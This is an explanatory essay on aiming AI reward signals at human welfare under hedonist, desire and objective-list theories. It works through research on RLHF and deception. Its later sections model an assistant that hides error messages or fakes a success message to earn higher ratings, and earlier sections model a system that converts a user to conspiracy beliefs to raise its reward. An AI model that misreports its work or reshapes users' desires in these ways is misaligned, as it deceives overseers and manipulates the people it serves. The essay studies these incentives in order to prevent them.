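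In some tasks the developer can measure the state much more directly. A program could compute a checksum (a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does) for every photo before and after the move, then compare the two sets. This is still an observation, and a system that could alter the stored checksums could falsify it. But it is far more informative than the log, and it doesn't depend on what the owner notices.

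For most of what people want, no simple test can show whether they have got it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world includes a genocide in a country that the pictures hardly show. She would much prefer an otherwise similar world without the genocide, but she ranks the two about equally because she doesn't notice it. If she sees mass graves in a picture of a news broadcast, she ranks that world low, and the system may learn that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

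A person cares about latent variables, which she infers rather than senses directly. Her eyes receive light, but she cares whether the people she sees are alive and whether their smiles are happy. She also cares about the true values of these variables, not just her estimates. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, which is different from wanting them to look happy to her.

Latent variables are parts of a person's model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Someone may want the ghosts in her house to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do for her. The general difficulty, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and how to make them the target of an AI system. Trees are an easy case, because they form a pattern that an observer with very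 different concepts would also find useful for making predictions.

Having people rank the system's possible actions without the pictures would require them to predict what each action would do. They lack the time and knowledge for this, and sometimes even the concepts, as a medieval farmer would if asked about genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior would also miss some of what they want. Many people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they care.

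Part of the pointers problem looks easier now than it did in 2020, because today's language models can usually interpret "my photos are intact" the way people mean it, including many details that nobody spelled out. But a system that interprets the phrase correctly can still learn to produce a clean log if that is what gets rewarded.

### Changing what people want

A desire is satisfied when the world matches it. A system can therefore score well by changing people's desires instead of the world, even if its reward tracks the state of the world perfectly.

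Suppose a tenant badly wants a garden. Her desire has a strength of 8, so she scores +8 if she has a garden and −8 if she does not. An assistant that finds her a flat with a garden raises her score by 16 points. If there are no such flats, it can still raise her score by 8 points if it persuades her that she never really wanted a garden.

Adaptive preferences are desires that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. Jon Elster's book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen worried about people so used to hardship that they hardly want anything better. A theory that counts only the desires people have implies that they are fairly well off. Better information would help the orphan monk, who doesn't know what he is missing, but it may not help someone who knows what she is missing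 and stopped wanting it because wanting it hurt.

Some changes of desire are harmless or welcome. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave up the desire theory because he saw no good way to handle them. In Heathwood's example, all his life a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party he decides he wants easy listening. It would be silly to play rock and roll because he wanted it for longer. One solution is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. That gives the right answer when tastes change on their own, but it is a dangerous target for a system that can change people's tastes.

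*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The usual mathematical models of AI training have one fixed reward function, but the paper's model has a different one for each state of mind a person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person between states. In the main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the exposure at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him.

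This result comes from scoring each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, which is roughly how recommender systems learn from clicks. Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring every moment by what he wants at the end, and find it worse. The system is then rewarded for converting him even over a single step, because his original objection no longer counts. They compare this to RLHF for language models, where people judge an answer only after reading it and may already have been swayed by it.

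Scoring by what people want at the start can trap them in those desires, although it seems safer. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system will bring him back whenever he begins to doubt. It can also make people miserable for the sake of desires they no longer have. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he finds that he hates it.

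Having a system plan less far ahead can reduce some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where a person's desires can change only once, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the change leads to higher average scores in the long run. A system that plans only one step ahead might never convert Bob, but it would serve clickbait, because its planning leaves out the loss of trust that follows.

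They compare eight targets and find faults in each. The most cautious allows a plan only if all of the person's possible selves think it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, that rules out everything except doing nothing. It is also impossible to tell from the mathematics which changes are legitimate. If the same numbers described a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, the influence would look like good teaching. Because the numbers are invented, the examples prove only that the incentive exists, not how often real systems act on it.

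### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference for A over B is only an ordering without the reasons behind it, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation. People construct preferences from their values as they need them, and sometimes they can't. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom. She may not prefer either one to the other or find them equally good, yet a reward model has to give each option a number.

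Revealed preferences can also reflect addiction, as Gabriel noted, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds impulse purchases and social pressure. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), rewarding a system for satisfying preferences can't distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their suggestion that raters already apply something like these standards. On this view, a contractor who marks one answer as better is mostly judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not reporting what the user wants.

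A desire theorist can fairly reply that many of these objections are to inferring desires from choices, and that a theory like Heathwood's, which counts only genuine attraction, already excludes the addict's purchases. Preferences are also hard to leave out of the negotiation, since people will argue for the standards they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that richer alternatives must stay compact too. They suggest, as one option, keeping a separate score for each value so that hard choices stay visible.

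*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people's preferences can be coherent and locally accepted and still wreck a society. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let AI systems adapt to local preferences only above that minimum.

Standards have one clear advantage when harms are hidden. An assistant that discards its error messages fails a standard of honesty even if its owner is delighted with the result. But somebody still has to apply the standard, and an overseer who sees only the log can't judge the assistant's honesty any better than its work.

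### What would they say if they knew everything?

The usual fix is to aim at the rating that a fully informed overseer would give. In the formula above, she observes the whole state, so her expectation of R is R(s). She would give a lower rating for the hidden genocide, the corrupted photos and the descaler that ruins the coffee machine, but also for a secret affair that never affected anyone's experience. A developer who accepts the experience requirement would therefore have to ask her only how the people involved felt, given what they knew.

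What a fully informed overseer would want is a better target, but defining it doesn't tell the developer how to measure it. Nobody knows everything, so the developer has to predict what the informed overseer would say, usually with a model trained on the judgments of people who were not informed. Such a model is least reliable about the facts those people never saw.

Someone would also have to choose what information to show her and how, since nobody can take in a whole world. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, warns that even a perfect model of a human judge would not be enough. A system that searches through many options for the one she rates highest will tend to find one that looks good to her but may not be good.

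Becoming fully informed might also change a person greatly. Heathwood likes french fries, Tarantino films and baseball. If he were fully informed, he might prefer sea urchin, James Joyce and opera, but forcing these on him as he is now would do him no good. Peter Railton's version avoids this by appealing to what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. But the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self cares only about the uninformed one's welfare, but the theory would then be circular, because it would define what is good for him as whatever someone who wanted what is good for him would choose.

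Information also doesn't make desires sensible or stable. A man who knows he should see the dentist may still not want to go, and Heathwood thinks a fully informed person can coherently change his mind about what he wants for its own sake. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one idealised set of desires as the correct one is itself a value judgement. That choice doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either, since the best way to serve those desires may be to change the person who has them, as happened to Derek.

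Many of these difficulties are smaller if the developer asks a narrower question, such as "What would the owner say if she knew that 400 of her photos were damaged?" This question assumes that she learns one fact and that her tastes and character stay the same. She can probably answer it herself, and the developer can ask a sample of owners. This approach works only for harms that somebody has thought to ask about.

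A developer who asks the larger question may also end up outside the desire theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, giving people something they don't want satisfies no desire of theirs, even if they would want it once informed. A theory that counts this as a benefit is really an objective-list theory in which informed desires indicate what belongs on the list. Heathwood suspects that many who appeal to ideal desires secretly believe that some things are the wrong things to want.

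## Aiming the reward at a list of goods (objective-list theories)

Someone who thinks people can want the wrong things may prefer an objective-list theory, which names the things that are good for people. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some people accept that if she is informed, this is the best life for her. A list theorist can say that her life lacks important goods, however much she enjoys counting.

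List theorists disagree about why something belongs on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perfectionists follow Aristotle and say that goods belong on it because they develop human nature, so knowledge qualifies if seeking it is part of being human. Others appeal to basic needs, or say only that each item is good for people in its own way. Like hedonists and desire theorists, they all rely in the end on considered judgement about cases.

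### Three lists

The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion, and practical reasonableness (roughly, using one's own intelligence to shape one's life). Griffin, in *Well-Being*, lists accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships, and the parts of a life of one's own, such as autonomy and liberty. He reached his list by asking what informed people want, so his view draws on both desire theories and objective-list theories.

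Martha Nussbaum's list belongs to the capability approach, which she and Amartya Sen developed. It names ten things people should be *able* to do or be, including being healthy, thinking and imagining, living with others, planning a life, and having some control over their surroundings. Nussbaum offers it as a minimum that governments owe their citizens, not as a full theory of welfare.

None of the three writers had AI assistants in mind, but their lists suggest answers to cases like these:

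| List | Her husband hides an affair | A stranger secretly reads her messages and never uses them | An assistant tells her the wrong name for a flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | She loses knowledge and real friendship | No listed good clearly suffers | A small loss of knowledge |
| Griffin | She loses understanding, a deep relationship and some autonomy | No clear loss, unless liberty includes privacy | Little or no loss, since the mistake is trivial |
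| Nussbaum | She is less able to plan her life and to share it on honest terms | A loss, since the list includes freedom from unwarranted searches | No loss, as long as she can look it up |

On all three lists, the affair makes her life worse even if she never hears of it. The lists differ on whether the stranger's secret reading does too. Finnis could say that the stranger wrongs her without making her life any worse, as the hedonist said about the unfaithful husband. Or his list may be too short. Aristotle thought that an account of the good life must leave nothing out, so anyone who thinks the secret reading harms her should conclude that Finnis's list is missing a good.

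Nussbaum's answer about the flower comes from her interest in what people are able to do. A government that bans books harms even citizens who would never have read them, because it takes away their ability to find things out. One wrong flower name doesn't take away that ability. But if the walker gets all her information from the same assistant, and it steers her away from other sources, her position is closer to that of the citizens.

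### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose an assistant fills a man's Fridays with chamber music, which bores him. Aesthetic experience is on Finnis's list, so the concerts should be good for him. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good for a person when it would not attract him at all, even if he were rational and informed. Finnis accepts the consequence and holds that taking part in a basic good is worth something even when it is "emotionally dry".

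Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds several ideas in this objection. One is that people cannot be estranged from their own good, which he thinks every theory has to reject. His example is John, who is convinced that only what brings him closer to God can benefit him. When one of his everyday wishes comes true, John says it does nothing for him. A desire theorist must reply that he is mistaken, and therefore estranged from his own good. The theorist might add that John can't be *completely* estranged from something he wants. But a hedonist can say the same about a man who disapproves of his own pleasure, so this reply doesn't favour desire theories over all the others.

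Another idea in the objection is that nothing benefits a person who feels nothing about it. Alwood accepts this and points out that it counts against simple desire theories too, because on those theories a person can benefit from events she never hears about.

List theorists who accept this objection usually adopt a hybrid theory, on which something benefits a person only if it is on the list and the person enjoys or wants it. Parfit and Joseph Raz both discussed such views. On a hybrid theory, the concerts do not benefit the bored man. The deceived wife enjoys her marriage, but the friendship she enjoys is not real, so she misses the benefit of a real one. A hybrid theorist can therefore answer the objection and still count some losses that nobody feels.

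This depends on how the theorist words the requirement. Alwood writes that something is good for a person only if she has positive feelings about it. This limits what can benefit her but not what can make her worse off, so the wife could still have lost something. He also writes that a person's well-being can't get worse unless the quality of her experience does. On that wording the wife is no worse off, because the quality of her experience has not changed. A developer would have to choose between the two wordings, since only the first allows for a reason, for the wife's own sake, to penalise an assistant that helps her husband delete his messages.

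According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some non-hedonists, including Richard Kraut and Uriah Kriegel, keep the experience requirement. Their list would contain kinds of experience, perhaps including that of following a difficult proof. A reward based on this list might favour a hard book over a pleasant nap, which a hedonist reward might not. But the wife's experience is the same whether her husband is faithful or hides an affair well, so this reward would ignore the affair just as a hedonist one would.

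A blunter reply to the objection is that some people are wrong about what is good for them, and that a theory can be true even if it sounds élitist.

### Turning a list into a reward

The simplest reward based on a list adds up the goods:

R(s) = w₁g₁(s) + w₂g₂(s) + … + wₙgₙ(s)

Each g measures how much of one good the state s contains, and each w is the weight the developer gives that good.

The main attraction of rewarding a list of goods is that someone can check each item without asking whether anybody is pleased. Suppose an assistant manages a family's email and tutors their daughter. A program can compare what the assistant told the parents with what it did. The access log shows whether it opened messages it had no reason to open, and a test taken without the assistant shows whether the daughter has learned fractions. The assistant could fail all three checks even if the family were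 delighted with it.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) test chatbots in this way in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted sets of criteria into 809 yes-or-no questions, 460 about desirable chatbot behaviour and 349 about harmful behaviour. One AI model plays a user for up to six turns, and another reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the chatbot to choose. The chatbot passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options. Comparing the courses is not enough, and it makes no difference whether the learner would have preferred a straight answer.

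A list also suits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of scoring each value separately. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note that developers can already train for traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately. A single total might hide a fall in honesty if friendliness rose at the same time. Even with separate scores, someone has to decide whether any amount of friendliness can make up for a lie and, if so, how much.

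### Who writes the list, and who has to live by it

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on seven goods. Six of them (character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and financial stability) come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs a research programme on flourishing at Harvard. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability because it helps to sustain the others. Hilliard and colleagues added the seventh, faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele treats religious community as one path to flourishing rather than a component of it.

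Faith was one of the areas where the models did worst. A developer would therefore push a model to pay more attention to faith by training on all seven goods, but not by training on VanderWeele's six. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) at least names in its title the view of the good life it uses. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead let more people write the criteria by inviting outside experts and affected communities to submit them, with evidence for each. They concede that people who agree on a broad aim may still disagree about where support turns into flattery.

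How the goods are weighted matters as much as which goods are on the list. Hilliard and colleagues combine their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. If a model scores 80 on six goods and 5 on the seventh, the ordinary average is 69 and the geometric mean is 54. The geometric mean makes it harder for a model to get a high total while neglecting one good, but it also gives great power to whoever adds an item to the list. ImpactBench's main results count every conversation equally, so a set of criteria with many questions counts for more than one with few. The researchers also tested a version that gives each set the same weight.

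Another objection to objective-list theories is that they are paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers list theorists two defences. They can put autonomy on the list, so that running a person's life for her own good is itself a loss to her. They can also point out that accepting a theory of welfare doesn't commit anyone to interfering, since one can think the grass-counter is wasting her life and still insist that everybody leave her alone.

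The second defence is weaker for a developer than for a philosopher, because a reward does direct a system's behaviour. An assistant trained to increase the goods in the grass-counter's life would have an incentive to get her to stop counting. Even a reward for autonomy can be overbearing. The learner in the course example asked for a decision and got questions, which may be good teaching, but a tired adult who wants someone else to pick the restaurant could fairly find it annoying.

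Laukkonen and colleagues would let people choose. Some may want a system that simply follows instructions, and others may want one that holds them to their long-term goals. This is sensible, and it moves the proposal partway back towards desire theories, because the user's desires now determine which list applies to her. It also works badly for harms she doesn't know about, because she can't ask for protection against a risk she has never heard of.

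### What happens to the goods left out

Any practical list will be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what this can lead to. A state of the world in the model is a set of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. More of each attribute is better, and each has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. People's true utility depends on all L attributes, but the designer can give the system only a proxy that depends on fewer of them. The system then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

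When the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty. The same numbers work for a tutoring system whose reward includes a student's knowledge, x, but omits her friendships, y. How well her life goes is x + y. Neither good can fall below zero, and her time and energy limit her to

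2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further point of either good costs twice as much as the one before. She starts with 3 of each. If the system uses up her spare time first, her life might change like this:

| Knowledge | Friendships | Resources used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Her knowledge rises in every row, so the reward does too. The first step is a real improvement and brings her close to the best possible total, 6.64. After that, the system gives up friendship for smaller and smaller gains in knowledge, and losing the last two points of friendship adds only a quarter of a point of knowledge. This happens because seeing friends takes time she could spend studying, even if the system isn't hostile to them.

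When omitted goods fall to their floors, people don't necessarily end up worse off, since gains elsewhere might make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. This means roughly that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without reaching a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If the condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, pushing the proxy to its limit will take utility below any given level. Economic models commonly assume that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources, and these assumptions tend to make the condition true.

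Neth finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. If the student starts with 2 of each good, her total is 4, and the same training still ends at 4.25 because friendship can't fall below zero. The condition is too weak because it holds in this example even though she gains slightly. It is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although a bad proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

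Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted good is now above its floor and every achievable state in which that good is at its floor is worse than the present. The student who starts with 3 of each good meets this condition, since the best life she can have without friends scores 4.25 and her current life scores 6, but the student who starts with 2 of each does not. Actual Balance is easier to apply than the original condition because a developer can ask, for each good missing from the list, whether any achievable amount of the listed goods would make up for losing it entirely. Most people would probably say no for privacy or friendship.

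Both results concern the long run, and neither establishes how soon the damage begins. A decent proxy may do a lot of good if the system doesn't optimize for it too strongly, as the second row of the table shows.

Training can also harm goods that are on the list, because the developer has to measure them indirectly. Neth describes a university department that counts publications to improve its research. The count helps at first, but then staff start sending journals slight variations of the same paper. The number of papers was a fair sign of good research only while nobody was trying to raise it. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for test scores may raise them without improving students' understanding.

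### Repairing an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main remedies. The first is to have the system leave every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the system then has to hold steady many things that nobody has listed for it.

The second is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals a person checks the current state and either rewrites the proxy or switches the system off. To decide what to include, she compares the attributes' *sensitivity*, roughly how much utility she would gain by spending a little more on each. In the second row of the table, a little more time spent on friendships would add 1.5 times as much to the total as the same time spent on knowledge, so the person should now reward friendships. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, each period of optimisation raises utility until the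 best remaining candidates are equally sensitive.

The guarantee assumes that the system changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. Without the second assumption, the system might destroy any amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If both assumptions hold, the system keeps everything else fixed, and the proxy always pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive, then the process reaches the best possible state.

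The person in this model sees the state itself every time she checks, but when harm goes unnoticed, she doesn't. If the student tells the tutor's developers that everything is fine, they will not know that it is time to reward friendships. Neth similarly objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and anyone who could do that would not need a proxy.

He suggests the more modest policy of stopping whenever things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. But the harm may show up late or have some other cause, and even several proxies can miss a good that nobody can measure. A list benefits people most when someone with access to the facts measures each item and occasionally checks for missing goods.

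### Lists in current use

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that preventing harm is too narrow a goal and that developers should also train AI systems to support flourishing. They expect a good life to involve pleasure, fulfilled desires, listed goods and virtues, and decline to choose between them. One of their suggested measures is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task and also learn to do it alone. This measure is a good fit for an objective list because a user who has become dependent on an assistant may be very satisfied with it.

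*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) suggests using established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. This list is broader than pleasure, but the answers are still self-reports, so the deceived wife would give her relationships the highest score.

Existing benchmarks mostly grade what chatbots say. Hilliard and colleagues asked 28 models 1,229 questions and had other AI models judge the free-text answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, which showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time. The models did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one case, a chatbot analysed the data for a student's psychology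 paper and gave little useful feedback, though a student in a hurry might well have given it a thumbs up.

These rates probably overstate how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because the researchers told the simulated users to try to make it fail. Outside experts' majority verdicts matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is reasonable for questions this vague. A larger problem is that the benchmark measures the chatbot's behaviour with simulated users, so it relies on other research to show that this behaviour affects real people's welfare.

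Some developers also write users' long-term interests into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to respect their right to make their own decisions, and to avoid both flattery and moralising. Under the constitution, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection, which is a test based on informed desires. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on respecting users' ties to other people, meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

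Documents like these can become part of the reward when an AI model grades answers against them. They rarely give numerical weights, so the grader resolves conflicts between principles in a way that is hard to inspect. Laukkonen and colleagues call the grader a "black-box moral arbiter". The grader also usually sees only the conversation. If an assistant writes that the family's photos are safe, the grader can judge whether the message sounds honest and kind, but it cannot check whether the photos are still on the drive.

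## Working out when a reward signal favours concealment

Whether ratings favour hiding a failure depends on what the owner of the photo archive thinks an empty log means. Lang and colleagues show how to calculate when ratings favour hiding it.

### The apparent return

They describe the overseer by her belief, B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each possible course of events s after seeing the observation o. The belief can come from careful reasoning or a bad guess, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. Her rating follows the true return G, averaged over everything she thinks may have happened:

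G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is what she sees when s happens, G_obs is the apparent return, and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that she considers possible.

A policy is a system's rule for choosing its actions. Its true value, J, is the average of G over everything that might happen under the policy, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a policy with the highest J_obs. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

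### The photo archive in numbers

Suppose the owner would give these scores if she knew everything: +4 for a successful move, −2 for corruption that appears in the log, −3 for corruption that the assistant keeps silent about, and 0 for no attempt. Silent corruption is worse because she wants to be told. The move succeeds half the time, and success produces the same message whether or not the assistant discards errors.

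An assistant that logs its errors shows the owner what happened. Its true and apparent values are therefore the same:

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1

An assistant that discards its errors has a true value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5, so it is the worse choice. But when the move fails, the owner sees an empty log. Let p be the probability that she reads it as silent corruption. Otherwise she assumes that the assistant never tried. An empty log then looks worth −3p to her, and the apparent value of discarding errors is

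0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3p) = 2 − 1.5p

This is more than 1 whenever p is below 2/3. At p = 0.2, discarding errors appears to be worth 1.7, against 1 for logging them. In each failed move she scores the empty log at −0.6 when the true value is −3, an overestimate of 2.4. Half the moves fail, so the mean overestimate is 1.2.

At p = 0.6, the owner thinks an empty log probably hides a failure, but her ratings still favour the assistant that hides it, by 1.1 to 1.

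The rule behind the threshold is simple. Taking no attempt as zero, ratings favour silence when

p < cost of a reported failure / cost of a hidden failure

The chance of success does not affect the comparison, because the two policies differ only when the move fails. Lang and colleagues find the same pattern in their software example, where a reported failure carries a penalty of 5 and a hidden one a penalty of 5 + r, where r is how much the overseer dislikes being misled. The threshold is 5/(5 + r). When they trained small simulated systems with different values of r and p, the behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

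A developer could lower the threshold by penalising hidden failures more heavily. Scoring silent corruption at −10 lowers it from 2/3 to 1/5. However, the owner applies this penalty only in proportion to her suspicion, so no penalty is large enough if she never suspects anything.

Treating reported failures more leniently also works. If the owner scored reported corruption at −0.5, the threshold would fall to 1/6, and a suspicion of 0.2 would be enough to make honesty the higher-scoring choice. But the assistant would also take more risks. An honest assistant gains from attempting the move only if the chance of success is above 1/3 when reported corruption scores −2, and that minimum falls to 1/9 when it scores −0.5.

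### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways a system trained on such ratings can go wrong. To define them, they measure how much better (the overestimation error) or worse (the underestimation error) each course of events looks than it is, and average each error over everything a policy might do. They then compare the trained policy with the truly best policy.

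The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher mean overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the truly best policy. Discarding the archive's error messages is an example. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

The system shows overjustification if it has a lower mean underestimation error and a lower true value, meaning that it corrects the overseer's overly low opinion but achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour describing the work in detail, the adviser is better informed but the meeting is less useful.

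Their main theorem again assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. If one policy is best according to the ratings but not in truth, and another is best in truth but not according to the ratings, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

The proof rests on one identity. Any course of events is either overestimated or underestimated by the gap between its apparent and true returns, so averaging over a policy gives

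mean overestimation − mean underestimation = J_obs − J

Switching from the truly best policy to the one the ratings favour raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation with a lower J is overjustification. For the photo archive at p = 0.2, the difference rises from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, and all of the increase is overestimation.

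A more suspicious owner can push the assistant into overjustification. Suppose the drive is old and the move has only a one in four chance of success. The best thing to do is leave the archive alone, for a score of 0, since an attempt with honest logging is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.5. But this owner reads an empty log as silent corruption with probability 0.8:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at p = 0.8 |
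|---|---|---|
| Leave the archive alone | 0 | −2.4 |
| Attempt the move and log errors | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attempt the move and discard errors | −1.25 | −0.8 |

Her ratings favour the logged attempt. The assistant risks her photos to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

Making her more trusting wouldn't help. If the assistant attempts the move and discards errors, a failure looks to her just like leaving the archive alone, and a success looks much better. So discarding errors gets higher ratings than the best policy does at every value of p. Lang and colleagues prove the same for their own example whenever the installation could succeed but is too unlikely to succeed for the system to be right to try it.

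The owner also can't always solve the problem by choosing her ratings carefully. In a case adapted from another of their examples, an assistant can leave the archive alone, fake a success message, or actually try to move the archive. Trying is the best option, but it occasionally fails and visibly leaves everything where it was. A fake success looks identical to a real one. If she rates the success message above an archive that hasn't moved, faking it is the surest way to a high rating. If she rates it lower, the assistant does best by leaving the archive alone. No consistent way of rating what she sees gives the real move the highest expected rating.

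The gap between apparent and true value closes if the overseer knows the system's policy and reasons correctly about it. An owner who knows that the assistant always discards errors will take an empty log to mean corruption, so p = 1 and the policy gets its true value of 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a belief that was accurate when the assistant mostly skipped difficult jobs may be wrong a month later. A developer could get part of the benefit by investigating a sample of empty logs and telling the raters how many hid a failure.

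The theorem doesn't predict how large the errors will be, and it assumes that overseers choose according to the sigmoid formula, using expected returns calculated from their beliefs. Real people are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues expect that this won't reduce the errors. Overestimation alone doesn't prove that training chose the wrong policy, because overseers can overestimate even the best policy available. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models behave this way.

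The model also leaves out the system's ability to influence the overseer's belief by talking to her, which chatbots do all the time. In the model, what she sees depends only on the state. An assistant that can write "your photos are safe" has a more direct way to lower p than an empty log.

### Scoring silence under each theory of welfare

So far, silent corruption has scored −3. A desire theorist would accept that score because the owner wanted her photos intact and also wanted to know if they weren't. The score is different under other theories of welfare. The table below keeps reported corruption at −2 under every theory and compares discarding errors with an honest policy worth 1.

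| Theory | Score for silent corruption | True value of discarding errors | Apparent value at p = 0.2 | Ratings favour silence when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfaction | −3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | p is below 2/3 |
| Objective list that counts false belief as a loss | −4 | 0 | 1.6 | p is below 1/2 |
| Hedonism, if nobody ever feels the loss | 0 | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Hedonism, with an even chance of a felt loss of 10 | −5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | p is below 2/5 |

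The final column assumes that the overseer scores outcomes by the theory in that row.

Under three of the four scorings, silence is a mistake that the ratings reward. The developer can try to correct it by showing the owner more or making her more suspicious. A hedonist target, however, does favour silence if nobody ever feels the loss. The apparent value of silence then equals its true value, so there is no overestimation and no deceptive inflation. Training has worked as intended, and anyone who dislikes the result has to change the target.

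Reported corruption scores −2, so if a later discovery would score −10, silence scores better under hedonism only while the chance of discovery is below 20%. That chance is hard to estimate for a file that someone might open in thirty years. A developer who sets it to zero because no complaint has arrived yet is assuming that the corruption will never be discovered.

### Weighing the theories

Few developers will be certain of one theory. They could instead give each theory a credence, meaning the probability that it is true, and average the scores. Let h be the credence in hedonism, assume that nobody will ever feel the damage, and split the rest evenly between the desire theory and the list. Silent corruption then scores

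h × 0 + (1 − h) × (−3.5)

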